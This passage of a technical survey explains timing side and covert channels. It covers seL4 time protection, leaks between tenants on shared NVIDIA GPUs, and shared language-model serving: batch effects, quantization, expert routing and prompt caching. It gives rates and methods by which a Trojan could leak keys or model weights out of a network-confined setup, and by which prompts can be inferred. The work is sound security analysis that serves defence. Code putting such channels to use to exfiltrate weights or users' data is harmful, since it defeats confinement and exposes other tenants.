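- Each domain has its own buffer, and the kernel copies data from one to the other during the switch. In Sethu's tests this removed the relationship between Crypto's reads and Red's timings, but it added an overhead of about 19 to 34 per cent per page.
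- The buffer gets a colour of its own. This wastes cache space, since a typical Arm board has only 16 colours, and the kernel still has to reset that part of the cache at each switch.
- The kernel performs that reset by reading the whole buffer. This still leaks if the buffer has more lines than fit in a cache set, because the cache's choice of lines to discard is effectively random.

Copying is therefore the safe choice on existing hardware. Sethu concluded that a more efficient form of shared memory would need new hardware features or a different way of dividing the last-level cache. The team is now working with Cheshire, a RISC-V platform whose last-level cache can be divided into partitions of different sizes that can be flushed separately. In September 2026, the team was still adding the padding for those flushes.

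Even a short notification from A to B can leak information from B to A. The kernel writes to B's memory during the call, and the time this takes depends on what B has left in its cache partition. Buckley and colleagues point out that padding the call's duration would not be enough, because the addresses the kernel touches also depend on whether B is waiting for a message. Those accesses leave traces in the L1 cache, which A can examine as soon as the call returns.

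The policy language also has to become more precise. In the 2013 proof, A ⇝ B let B learn about all of A's memory. Extending that rule to hardware would also let B learn everything in A's cache partition, including information that A was not meant to send. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, by Sison, Buckley and colleagues, develops a form of intransitive nonleakage that separates permitted flows from covert ones. This property lets a policy specify which parts of the state may flow to another domain and when. An engineer could then let Crypto learn the contents of the buffer without letting it learn the rest of Red's cache state.

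### One core at a time

The formal work covers a single core that runs one thread at a time. Ge and colleagues allow several cores, but all the cores must run the same domain at once to stop a Trojan from signalling to a spy. Otherwise the Trojan could signal by flooding the memory bus, as on the VAX security kernel. Flushing and colouring do not affect the bus, because the two programs compete for bandwidth rather than stored contents. Intel processors can limit each core's memory bandwidth, but too imprecisely to close the channel. Buckley and colleagues also leave out the memory controller and physical signals such as heat and power use.

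Time protection also cannot stop a service from leaking a secret through its own reply times. If an encryption program takes longer with some keys than with others, anyone waiting for its reply can measure the difference. Buckley and colleagues regard this as a problem for the program's author, since the operating system does not control the algorithm.

Measurements since 2013 have supported Murray and colleagues' doubt that anyone could fully rule out timing channels on ordinary hardware. Ge and colleagues agree on their project's web page that complete time protection is impossible on present hardware, but say it becomes possible when the processor provides the right reset and partitioning mechanisms. Murray and Gerwin Klein, who both worked on the 2013 proof, also co-authored the later work with Buckley.

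The evidence that time protection can work is good for one small RISC-V core, where it closed every known timing channel with little overhead. The evidence is much weaker for large commercial processors, which contain far more hidden state and whose makers have not adopted the hardware-software contract that time protection requires. A RISC-V task group is considering whether to add support for time protection to the instruction set.

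### Checking the hardware design

An operating-system proof assumes that the hardware has certain properties, but engineers can check those properties against the processor's design. The register-transfer-level description of a chip specifies how every storage element changes in each clock cycle, so it includes timing, which the instruction set architecture leaves out.

To verify noninterference, an engineer gives two copies of a circuit different secrets but the same public inputs, and uses a solver to check whether their public outputs can differ in any cycle. If a secret delays a result, one copy produces it at least one cycle after the other, and the solver reports the difference.

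This could catch faults like the one in the second version of fence.t, which leaked only from certain starting states. A proof can cover every starting state, including any that tests miss. In 2023, Orenes-Vera and colleagues presented AutoCC, which automatically searches for covert channels in hardware that programs use in turn. *Granite*, the 2026 method for verifying processor designs, is part of the same broad effort. PlanV, a company in Munich, plans to verify the implementation of fence.t, but Ge and colleagues' project page does not yet list a result.

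Checking the hardware design requires access to it, which is easy to get for CVA6 but not for a commercial x86 or Arm chip. This check complements the kernel proof but cannot replace it, because even a correct fence.t instruction leaves timing channels open if the kernel fails to run it, or if a system call for H touches L's part of the cache.

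## Covert channels between tenants of shared GPUs

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. GPUs are expensive, and a small job leaves much of one idle, so cloud providers often put several tenants on one GPU, or on separate GPUs in one server. Outsiders know about the isolation between these tenants mostly from attempts to break it.

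### How tenants share a GPU

By default, programs on an NVIDIA GPU take turns. A scheduler inside the chip gives each one a time slice, much as a time-sharing mainframe did. NVIDIA also offers three other arrangements:

- Multi-Process Service (MPS) is software that merges several programs so that they can run at the same moment. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, warn against using it for tenants who distrust each other, because it does not separate their address spaces or contain their errors.
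- Virtual GPU (vGPU) software gives each virtual machine its own share of the GPU's memory, while the virtual machines take turns on the computing units.
- Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the computing units as well as the memory, so that tenants run side by side in separate partitions.

NVIDIA groups its GPUs' computing units into large clusters, and each MIG partition needs at least one cluster. The A100, the first GPU with MIG, has seven clusters, as *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) explains, and can have up to seven partitions.

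A provider can also give each tenant a whole GPU. Tenants in the same server then share only what lies outside the GPUs, such as main memory and the links between components.

NVIDIA states in its user guide that MIG "ensures one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients". According to the guide, each partition has its own ports on the crossbar (the switch between the computing units and memory), banks of the second-level (L2) cache, memory controllers and memory buses. A tenant's speed should therefore stay predictable even if a neighbour floods its own cache. On its current product page, NVIDIA offers MIG on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations and calls the partitions "fully isolated".

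### The isolation claim as a policy

The policy for two tenants, A and B, allows each to influence itself but not the other, so neither A ⇝ B nor B ⇝ A holds. This policy is transitive, so plain noninterference is the right definition. Tenants can read a clock, so the outputs in that definition must include the times at which results arrive. B must get the same results at the same times whether A is working or idle. NVIDIA promises something close to this when it says that a neighbour cannot affect a tenant's speed.

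Tenants in separate containers on one server send their requests to the same driver, the software that manages the GPU for the operating system. If the policy treated the driver as a domain of its own, with A ⇝ driver and driver ⇝ B, the intransitive definition would let B learn anything about the requests that A made before the driver acted. A useful proof would instead treat the driver as part of the machine and show that neither its replies to B nor their timing depends on A.

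The model behind such a proof would have to include at least:

- the computing units and their first-level caches;
- the crossbar, the L2 cache, the memory controllers and the GPU's memory, along with any command that affects more than one partition's share of them;
- the caches of address translations;
- any counters that the hardware uses to decide where to keep data;
- the driver, with its queues and locks;
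- the PCIe bus, which connects a GPU to the rest of the server, and NVLink, NVIDIA's faster link between chips;
- the server's main memory, its controllers, and the units that translate addresses for devices.

NVIDIA's list of divided hardware covers the first item and most of the second. Researchers have found covert channels through all the other items, and one through the L2 cache.

### Address translations, memory barriers and links

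Like an ordinary processor, a GPU keeps recent address translations in small caches. NVIDIA does not document these caches, so Zhang and colleagues worked out their structure by experiment. They found that on GPUs of the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, all MIG partitions share the last-level translation cache. On a commercial cloud, their covert channel through this cache carried up to 31,000 bits per second with about 99.8 per cent accuracy, and more than 25,000 bits per second while the sending tenant was training a neural network. They reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022.

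Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) report in *Behind Bars* that NVIDIA has since said it closed this channel in its next generation of GPUs, Hopper. They found a different channel on Hopper, in the L2 cache, which MIG does divide. They confirmed that one partition cannot push another's data out of the cache, so prime-and-probe fails. But programs use memory barriers, commands that force memory operations to take effect in order, and a barrier in one partition affects the others. On Hopper, the system issues barriers whenever a program starts a new task on the GPU. Starting tasks repeatedly in one partition slowed certain reads in another by about 0.7 per cent.

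That small delay was enough for a covert channel with a capacity of 1,570 bits per second. It also worked as a side channel. Gu and colleagues used the pattern of delays to identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with a score of about 94 per cent. For one small model, they could distinguish replies whose lengths differed by a single token (a word or piece of a word) 97 per cent of the time. An engineer who modelled only the contents of the L2 cache, and not these delays, could have proved the partitions isolated.

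Covert channels can also use the links between chips. *Veiled Pathways*, by Miao and colleagues (2024), describes a covert channel between MIG partitions through the PCIe bus, which MIG leaves shared. *NVBleed* (2025), by Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, describes one between programs on different GPUs joined by NVLink. The programs used competition for the link to send about 70,000 bits per second with an error rate just under 5 per cent. Ordinary users could also read performance counters that recorded NVLink traffic, including traffic from other users' programs.

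### Page migration on Grace Hopper

The fastest channels between MIG partitions on recent hardware come from *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, October 2026). The study examined the GH200, or Grace Hopper, a module that joins a 72-core Arm processor to a Hopper GPU. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly, which helps with models that do not fit in its own memory. Those reads are slow, so the hardware counts how often the GPU uses each region of the processor's memory. When a count reaches a threshold, 256 by default, the hardware notifies the driver, which moves the page in use into the GPU's memory. Reads of that page then become faster, so a program can time them to tell whether the page has moved and how long the move took.

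All MIG partitions share two parts of this mechanism. One is the set of counters. The GPU has only 256, and MIG does not divide them among partitions. If a program in one partition uses many regions of memory, the hardware takes counters away from regions that another partition was using. The second partition's count then restarts from zero, and its page does not move when it otherwise would. Prime-and-probe works the same way, but with cache lines instead of counters.

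The other is the driver, which handles notifications in sequential stages and uses the same work queue as page faults from other programs. It also needs locks that other memory operations may be holding. Activity in one partition can therefore delay a page move in another.

To test the channels, Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent messages of 10,000 random bits between partitions. The counters carried 8,500 bits per second with an error rate of 1.5 per cent. Using two groups of counters at once raised the rate to 15,500 bits per second, with errors of roughly 5 per cent. The rate did not quite double because the extra page moves interfered with each other in the driver. Delays in the driver alone carried about 8,100 bits per second with 4 per cent errors, but that channel worked in only about half of the runs.

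The driver delays revealed what kind of work another tenant was doing, without that tenant's cooperation. The researchers recorded delays while a tenant in another partition ran one of 20 language models, and trained a classifier on the recordings. The classifier identified the model about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. A classifier trained on one cloud and tested on another was right 72 per cent of the time. The same method identified programs that used only the CPU with up to 89 per cent accuracy, so a tenant can leak information through this mechanism without using the GPU.

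They also estimated how many tokens one model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, had processed, counting both the prompt and the reply. In an experiment with only 20 prompts, the estimate was off by 4.6 tokens on average.

The percentages in these side-channel results may not hold for a busy commercial service. The largest of the 20 models had about 3 billion parameters, and the classifier only had to choose from a known list. Much of the signal came from the program starting up and shutting down, which would rarely happen in a service that keeps one model loaded for weeks. The length estimate also assumed that the model handled one request at a time, while large services usually process many together.

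NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it did not consider them a security issue, because the leakage was coarse and because tenants who distrust each other do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answered that their channels don't require a shared NVLink. NVIDIA's first point is reasonable for the side channels, which revealed the identity of a model and the length of its text but none of the words. It is not reasonable for the covert channels, because a cooperating sender can use them to transmit thousands of bits of its choice every second. NVIDIA may decide that its customers need not worry about such a sender, but it promises them more than that in its user guide.

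### Two GPUs and one memory controller

Giving each tenant a whole GPU removes all the channels inside the chip. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) reports a channel that remains. The main test machine had two GPUs with no NVLink between them. Each GPU had its own connection to the server and its own IOMMU, the unit that translates a device's memory addresses and keeps it out of memory it has no right to use. But both GPUs reached main memory through the same memory controller. When one GPU wrote to main memory, the other took longer to read its own data there.

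The delay depended on how widely the writes were spread. At 4 gigabytes per second, writing repeatedly to a small area barely slowed the other GPU's reads, while writing across a large area slowed them by about 80 nanoseconds. This is probably because each IOMMU keeps a limited number of recent translations. When a GPU writes to more pages than that, the IOMMU has to look up the missing translations in main memory, and those lookups compete with the other GPU's reads.

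Two experiments support this explanation. The effect disappeared when Song and colleagues switched the IOMMUs off and returned when they switched them back on. On a server with two memory controllers, a GPU's reads slowed by 336 nanoseconds when its neighbour used the same controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when it used the other. The second result is more conclusive, because switching off an IOMMU changes other things about how data travel, and nobody observed the lookups directly.

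This covert channel is slow. It carried a 512-bit message at 20 bits per second without error. In single tests, the error rate was 0.5 per cent at 50 bits per second and about 9 per cent at 100. According to the capacity formula, doubling the speed from 50 to 100 bits per second raises the capacity only from about 48 to 56 bits per second.

A program sharing a GPU with a language model can learn something about how long the model's replies are, because the model keeps writing to memory for longer when a reply is longer. When Song and colleagues set the length of each reply, the durations their program measured ranked the replies by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. When the model ended its replies on its own, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.80. These figures cover only runs in which the program detected where each request began and ended, which it did in six of nine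 attempts with the larger models.

They also tried to detect refusals, which are often shorter than answers. On a small Qwen model, the method was right about 95 per cent of the time. On a larger Qwen model, accuracy was 65 and 82 per cent in two runs, and a third run failed. The method did not work reliably on a Llama model. It could not work on a Mistral model, which gave full-length answers to the prompts it might have refused. The channel reveals how long the GPU was busy, but whether that reveals a refusal depends on how the model responds to such prompts.

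The attacks succeeded only under fairly restrictive conditions. In every successful attack, the model used main memory constantly, because it was too big for its GPU or had been set up as if it were. Requests also had to come at least a couple of seconds apart. Song and colleagues also tested vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, with an add-on called LMCache that stores intermediate results in main memory. Detection was no better than chance in any of the four configurations they tried, including some designed to provoke a leak. That setup writes to memory in short bursts, and the channel seems to need a sustained flow of about 2 gigabytes per second or more.

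### A key in a fraction of a second, a terabyte in decades

A channel with measured rate R and error rate p has a capacity of approximately R(1 − H(p)). For the counters on Grace Hopper, 8,500 bits per second with 1.5 per cent errors gives a capacity of about 7,500 bits per second. The next table lists the capacities of the other channels and the time each would need to send a 256-bit encryption key or a terabyte of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

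| Shared component | Measured rate, bits per second | Error rate | Capacity, bits per second | 256-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 70,600 | 4.8% | 51,000 | 0.005 seconds | 5 years |
| Address translations (Ampere) | 31,000 | 0.2% | 30,400 | 0.008 seconds | 8 years |
| Page counters, two groups | 15,500 | 5% | 11,100 | 0.02 seconds | 23 years |
| Page counters, one group | 8,500 | 1.5% | 7,500 | 0.03 seconds | 34 years |
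| Driver delays | 8,100 | 4% | 6,100 | 0.04 seconds | 41 years |
| Memory barriers (Hopper) | varied | varied | 1,570 | 0.16 seconds | 161 years |
| Main memory controller | 50 | 0.5% | 48 | 5 seconds | 5,300 years |

The capacities for page migration are rough estimates, because Nazaraliyev and colleagues counted lost and extra bits as errors, while the formula assumes that every error is a flipped bit. All the rates are only lower limits, like Hu's figures for fuzzy time.

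Even the slowest channel can send a key in seconds, and passwords are shorter. A thousand words of English take up about 48,000 bits without compression, so the page counters could carry a confidential prompt or reply of that length in under seven seconds. If a Trojan is running inside a tenant's partition, everything of this size is at risk, even if the channel's capacity is reduced tenfold.

Model weights are much safer, but less safe than the table suggests. Copies of a popular model may run on a great many machines. A thousand Trojans, each paired with a spy on the same machine, could send different parts of the file and together leak a terabyte through the page counters in about 12 days. An attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs to leak only the key, not the whole terabyte.

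A Trojan in a public cloud can usually send data out over the network, so it doesn't need a covert channel. Covert channels between GPUs matter most where somebody has deliberately cut off the network, which is Lampson's confinement problem. A company faces this problem when it runs untrusted code next to secret weights and blocks the code's network connections.

Tenants whose own software does not deliberately leak data need to worry only about side channels. In the studies of MIG and of main memory described here, side channels revealed which model or program a tenant was running, the length of a prompt or reply, and sometimes whether the model had refused. None of the studies recovered a key or any text, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues expect finer attacks. The page counters could let a spy estimate, to within about 5 per cent, how many times a victim had accessed a region of memory, which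 would matter if that number depended on a secret.

### What confidential computing covers

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode protects a tenant from the owner of the server. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists its goals as preventing the host from reading or changing the tenant's code and data, and preventing anyone from reading them by attaching a probe to a bus. The GPU encrypts whatever it exchanges with the processor, and the tenant can check that the hardware and its firmware are genuine before sending any data. The mode is not designed to stop sophisticated physical attacks or denial of service.

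The white paper's short section on side channels covers the controller that technicians use to manage a server remotely. The controller could give them access to tenants' data, so confidential mode locks that route. Confidential mode also disables the performance counters, because they could reveal what a program is doing. The paper does not discuss what one tenant can learn by timing its own work while another tenant is active.

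The modes that NVIDIA (2025) listed as supported in August 2025 avoid part of the problem. They give a virtual machine either one whole GPU or all eight GPUs in a server, so no other tenant shares the chip and the channels between MIG partitions cannot arise. NVIDIA has also planned to combine confidential computing with MIG. Gu and colleagues point out that an earlier NVIDIA white paper lists cache side channels among the threats this would mitigate. They could not test the claim because NVIDIA had not yet released the necessary driver, but their memory-barrier channel is a reason to doubt it for Hopper.

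When tenants have whole GPUs, the channel through main memory is still possible, because encryption does not hide timing. The practical effect of confidential mode is hard to predict. It normally passes data through a staging area called a bounce buffer. In Song and colleagues' experiments, which did not examine confidential mode, ordinary transfers through a bounce buffer produced no signal. Newer processors and Blackwell GPUs can transfer data without the buffer, which is faster but might bring the signal back.

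### Dividing more, switching off and moving apart

The most direct fix is to divide the resources that MIG left shared. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest giving each partition its own group of page counters. With seven partitions, each would get about 36 of the 256 counters, so the hardware would fail to track busy pages more often and some programs would slow down, though nobody has measured by how much. NVIDIA appears to have made this kind of fix before, when it closed the address-translation channel. It also told Gu and colleagues that Blackwell isolates MIG partitions more strongly, which weakens the signal from memory barriers. A weaker signal may still carry a key, and the published tests covered only Ampere and Hopper.

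Dividing the driver is harder. vGPU gives each virtual machine its own driver, but NVIDIA does not support it on Arm processors such as Grace. The separate drivers also pass their requests to one manager on the host, where the delays may reappear. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite a study by Di Santi and colleagues that found leakage through page faults between MIG partitions even when each was a separate vGPU.

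Operators can instead switch off the feature that leaks. Turning off automatic page migration would remove the counters and page moves that a spy times, and programs whose data fit in the GPU's memory would run almost as fast. Large models that also need the processor's memory would lose the speed that Grace Hopper was built to provide. Switching off the IOMMU closes the channel through main memory, which carries about 50 bits per second, but it leaves tenants less secure overall. The IOMMU stops one tenant's GPU from reading another tenant's memory, and without it a tenant could copy everything stored there.

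Noise has the same weakness here as it had on the VAX. When Gu and colleagues ran other programs on the GPU, two busy neighbours cut the channel's capacity from 1,570 bits per second to 770, so sending a key takes a third of a second instead of a sixth. A tenant could rent a second partition just to issue random barriers, but would then pay for two partitions to get a modest reduction. Gu and colleagues also suggest combining many short tasks into a few long ones, so that there are fewer barriers to detect. This helps an honest tenant hide its own activity but doesn't stop a Trojan, which can issue as many barriers as it needs.

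Song and colleagues tested a similar kind of camouflage for main memory. The victim keeps writing across a constant 256 megabytes, whatever its actual workload. Even after retraining on the disguised traffic, a spy could do no better than chance at telling a large working area from a small one. The extra writes use memory bandwidth, and the researchers did not measure how this would affect a real service. They also note that keeping the area constant is not enough, because the amount of traffic still affects the signal.

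The remaining option is to put tenants on separate hardware. Giving each tenant a whole GPU closes every channel inside the chip, but a provider that used to fit seven small tenants on a GPU may need up to seven times as many GPUs. Putting tenants on different memory controllers removes nearly all of the signal that Song and colleagues found, but a two-socket server like theirs then has room for only two groups of tenants who distrust each other. With one tenant per server, none of the channels in the table can reach another tenant, except where NVLink joins servers.

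Giving each tenant exclusive use of a GPU is roughly what Proctor and Neumann wanted in 1992, when they called for one processor per security level. A company that serves a large language model may fill all eight GPUs in a server anyway, so exclusive use costs it nothing extra. The added expense falls on customers with small jobs, for whom NVIDIA designed MIG. For them, sharing a GPU is reasonable if they trust their own code and the name and size of the work can safely become public, but it is a poor choice for untrusted code that can reach a long-lived key.

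### Could time protection work on a GPU?

Time protection relies on partitioning, flushing and padding, and MIG already does much of the partitioning. It may also reduce the competition for memory bandwidth that time protection could not control on ordinary processors. Each MIG partition has its own memory controllers and crossbar ports, so partitions should compete little for bandwidth within the GPU.

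But MIG partitions all run at the same time, so there is no switch between tenants at which to flush anything. To close the covert channels, the GPU would have to divide everything that affects speed, including every counter, and prevent commands in one partition from having side effects in another. The proofs by Buckley and colleagues do not cover domains that run side by side.

Time-slicing fits those proofs better, since tenants on a time-sliced GPU do take turns, but there is a lot of state to clear between turns. An H100, a Hopper GPU, has 132 computing units with their own caches, and a 50-megabyte L2 cache, about 200 times the size of the one on Ge and colleagues' x86 machine. A full flush might be practical if turns were long, but a language model that has to reply promptly cannot wait through other tenants' long turns. The flush would also have to clear state that currently persists.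 On Grace Hopper, the page counters keep their values after a program exits, and the driver clears them only when a program starts on an otherwise idle GPU.

Padding would have to apply mainly to the driver, which could handle each tenant's page moves at fixed times, whether or not other tenants had requests waiting. To set those times, engineers would need an upper limit on how long each request can take, including time spent waiting for locks. seL4 needs such limits too, and a GPU driver is far larger. A separation kernel for GPUs might be more realistic. It would put the few operations that tenants share into a program small enough to verify, and give each tenant a separate copy of everything else.

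Any such proof would also need NVIDIA's help. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes a proprietary and very complex system that researchers find difficult to inspect. Zhang and colleagues had to work out the structure of the translation caches, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues had to modify the driver to find out how many counters there were. NVIDIA has the circuit designs, so it could apply the two-copy check for hardware, with different activity neighboring each copy of a partition. Outsiders can only look for channels by measurement, and each one they find shows that the list was missing another component.

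## Interference between users of a shared language model service

Most people who use a language model send requests to a service rather than renting part of a GPU. A program called a serving engine runs everyone's requests through the same copy of the model. The hardware channels between tenants still exist beneath the engine, but the engine is software with published rules, so the purge test applies to it directly. If users A and B are not allowed to influence each other, the engine fails the test when removing A's requests would change B's answer or the time at which B receives it.

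### Batching and the key-value cache

A GPU is efficient only when it does many similar calculations at once, so the engine combines requests from different users into a batch. The engine works in steps, each with a limit on the number of tokens. A step may include part of a new prompt and the next token of several replies already under way. Requests join and leave between steps, so the requests batched with B's keep changing.

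The model computes sets of numbers called keys and values for each token it processes, and uses them again for every later token. The engine stores them in a key-value cache. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the text before it, so two prompts with the same opening can share the stored numbers up to the point where they differ. When the engine finds a match, called a hit, it skips computing those numbers again and the reply starts sooner.

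### Rounding that depends on the batch

A language model set to temperature 0 always picks the token it scores highest, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

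The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Many of the small GPU programs that do the model's arithmetic, called kernels but unrelated to operating system kernels, split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The resulting change in a score is tiny, but it can swap the two leading candidates for the next token, and the rest of the answer then differs.

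The engine as a whole is deterministic, since the same complete set of requests gives the same answers. But B's answer still fails the purge test because it depends on requests that B did not send.

In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to the SGLang engine at three levels of load. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the load changed the wording of 790 replies and the final answer to 33 problems. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it changed 484 replies and 16 answers. Accuracy hardly changed, so the new answers were right about as often as the old ones. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) found no overall effect on whether models refuse requests, but its test could only have detected a difference of about 4.7 percentage points or more.

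Thinking Machines Lab denies that this leaks information between requests in a batch. It is right about A's text, because the rounding depends on the size of the batch and not on what the other prompts contain. But the size of the batch is also information about A. A Trojan could send many requests to signal a 1 and none to signal a 0, and a spy could look for the change in its own answers. These studies did not measure how fast such a channel would be.

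### The cost of batch-invariant kernels

An engine is batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same output whatever else is in the batch. Xin and colleagues define this much as Goguen and Meseguer might have. Let F(x, s; B) be the output for prompt x and random seed s when the batch is in state B, with the model, machine and settings fixed. Then, for all B and B′,

F(x, s; B) = F(x, s; B′).

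Deleting A's requests is one way to change batch B into batch B′, so a batch-invariant engine passes the purge test if only the returned values count as outputs.

The simplest way to keep batch size from changing a model's output is to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, but this rules out the fastest method for some sizes. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers about Feynman this way. In a separate speed test, the standard vLLM engine handled 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, while the batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, or 42 after some improvement. The method also slows service for users who do not need reproducible output. In *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed it cut the throughput of a batch of 11 by 56 per cent, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

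Newer methods slow the service much less. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a constant shape, which lets most of the fast kernels stay in use. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape and reports 5.4 to 6.9 per cent more latency than standard vLLM. Detent instead finds the few settings that the engine normally chooses based on the batch, and holds them constant. Xin and colleagues measured its latency per token at 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard, against 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes. With slowdowns this small, a provider has little reason to leave this kind of interference in place.

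### Shared scales and crowded experts

Batch-invariant kernels help only if each user's output depends, mathematically, only on that user's input. Some efficiency measures break this assumption, so one user's input can affect another user's output.

Quantization can let user A's request affect the computation for user B's when the engine processes both in one batch. It saves time and memory by rounding the numbers inside a model to 8 bits. One method divides the range between the smallest and largest numbers into 255 equal steps. If the engine uses a single range for the whole batch, a large number in A's request makes the steps coarser for B. Suppose B's request produces the number 1.1. If the batch runs from 0 to 10, the engine rounds this to 1.098. If A's request stretches the range to 15, the engine rounds it to 1.118.

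In *Quantamination*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used this effect to recover a neighbour's text. In the runs that finished within four hours, they got 99.6 to 100 per cent of the tokens right. But the models were tiny, with at most 135 million parameters, and the attacker and victim were alone in a batch of two. A commercial service would have more noise. When the researchers sent one provider the same prompt 20 times at temperature 0, the returned probabilities varied. They found that one of vLLM's 8-bit modes uses the shared range by default. Giving each token its own range removes the channel completely and can be faster and more accurate.

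Mixture-of-experts models can also let one user's input affect another's output. They contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert accepts from a batch, so one user's tokens can crowd out another's. In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) changed Mixtral's answer to 1 + 1 from 2 to 1 by filling up an expert. They had to add the limit themselves because the standard version of Mixtral doesn't have one.

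The same competition can reveal what another user wrote. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied a design in which each expert picks its tokens from the whole batch. They recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages, but each message was a single common English word, and the model was the first two layers of Mixtral with its routing changed. The attacker also had a copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch and could have the victim's message processed repeatedly. The result is a good reason to avoid such routing in a shared service, but it is weak evidence about the risk on existing services.

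### Cached prompts at 17 providers

The key-value cache leaks information mainly through response times. If users share one cache, a fast reply to a long prompt suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers for prompt caching in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They compared reply times for random prompts with reply times for prompts whose opening had been sent before. The earlier sender was the same user in the first test, a colleague in the same organisation in the second, and a stranger in the third. They used 5,000-token prompts, 250 measurements of each kind and a very strict threshold, so false alarms are unlikely.

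The researchers found caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache between strangers for at least one model: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI did so for an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared a cache only within an organisation, as both companies stated in their documentation. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

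Checking whether somebody has sent a known text is easier than discovering an unknown one. Gu and colleagues could not extract prompts in practice, because they could not reliably detect one extra cached token. Each guess also puts the guessed text into the cache, which spoils repeat measurements. Laboratory attacks have done better. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) recovered 91.5 per cent of tokens in a simulation, using about 119 queries per token. Gu and colleagues doubted that an early version of this attack threatened real services, because its tests had no network delays and cleared the cache between measurements.

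Wu and colleagues presented another attack, PromptPeek, in *I Know What You Asked* at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Where the Savings Go* that it reconstructs a prompt token by token from the order in which replies return. Like the disk-arm channel, the attack needs no clock, but it relies on engines that serve the prompt with the longest cached match first.

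### Two users and one cached prefix

Suppose A has sent the service a confidential report of 1,024 tokens. B has a copy, wants to know whether anyone else is working on the report, and sends a prompt that starts with the same 1,024 tokens. Assume that the engine is batch-invariant and that B's first token takes 100 milliseconds if nothing is in the cache. Sun and Xiao measured a saving of about 68 milliseconds for a cache hit of this length, with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU.

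The service satisfies noninterference if only the text of the reply counts as output, because B gets the same answer with or without A's request. It fails if the time to the first token also counts, since B waits 32 milliseconds for that token with A's request and 100 milliseconds without it.

The engine can prevent this by giving each user a separate cache. The caches can share the same memory, because the engine mixes a different value for each user, called a salt, into the labels under which it stores that user's text. B's prompt then never matches A's, and B waits 100 milliseconds in both runs.

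User B's delay can still depend on user A. If A has just sent 4,096 tokens of unrelated text, which take about 300 milliseconds to process, and B's request is next in the queue, B has to wait for that processing to finish.

| Cache | A's request | B's first token, full run | B's first token, purged run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Finished earlier, same opening | 32 ms | 100 ms |
| Separate | Finished earlier, same opening | 100 ms | 100 ms |
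| Separate | Just ahead in the queue, unrelated text | 400 ms | 100 ms |

Separate caches hide what user A wrote, but not when A was active or how much A sent. Salts also leave the cache's memory shared, so a busy A can push out user B's stored text and slow B's next prompt.

To allow for this, Sun and Xiao use a form of noninterference that replaces the text A shares with others with random text of the same length, rather than deleting A's requests. The mask for processors similarly replaced H's actions with idle slots. Separate caches satisfy this definition if the timing and length of A's requests do not depend on the secret. The definition is sensible for a customer who only wants to keep a report private, but too weak for Lampson's customer, whose Trojan can choose when to send requests.

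To remove the queueing delay as well, the provider would have to reserve part of every step for each user, even when that user had nothing to run. This would waste the spare capacity that batching exists to use.

### Where the saved time goes

A provider might prefer to keep one shared cache and delay B's reply so that a hit looks like a miss. Gu and colleagues suggested this, noting that the provider would still save GPU time. Sun and Xiao found that this saving reveals the hit, because the engine never sits idle while requests are waiting and so processes every request queued behind the hit sooner. On vLLM, a 1,024-token hit made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. An attacker who sent some of those requests can detect the hit from their timing, however well the provider disguises B's reply.

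The success score is the chance of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache, minus the chance of answering "cached" when it is not. Guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. With background traffic replayed from a real service at up to half the engine's capacity, a single attempt scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Timing the tested request itself scored at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text when the engine was a quarter or half full, because ordinary queueing hid the difference between cached and uncached text.

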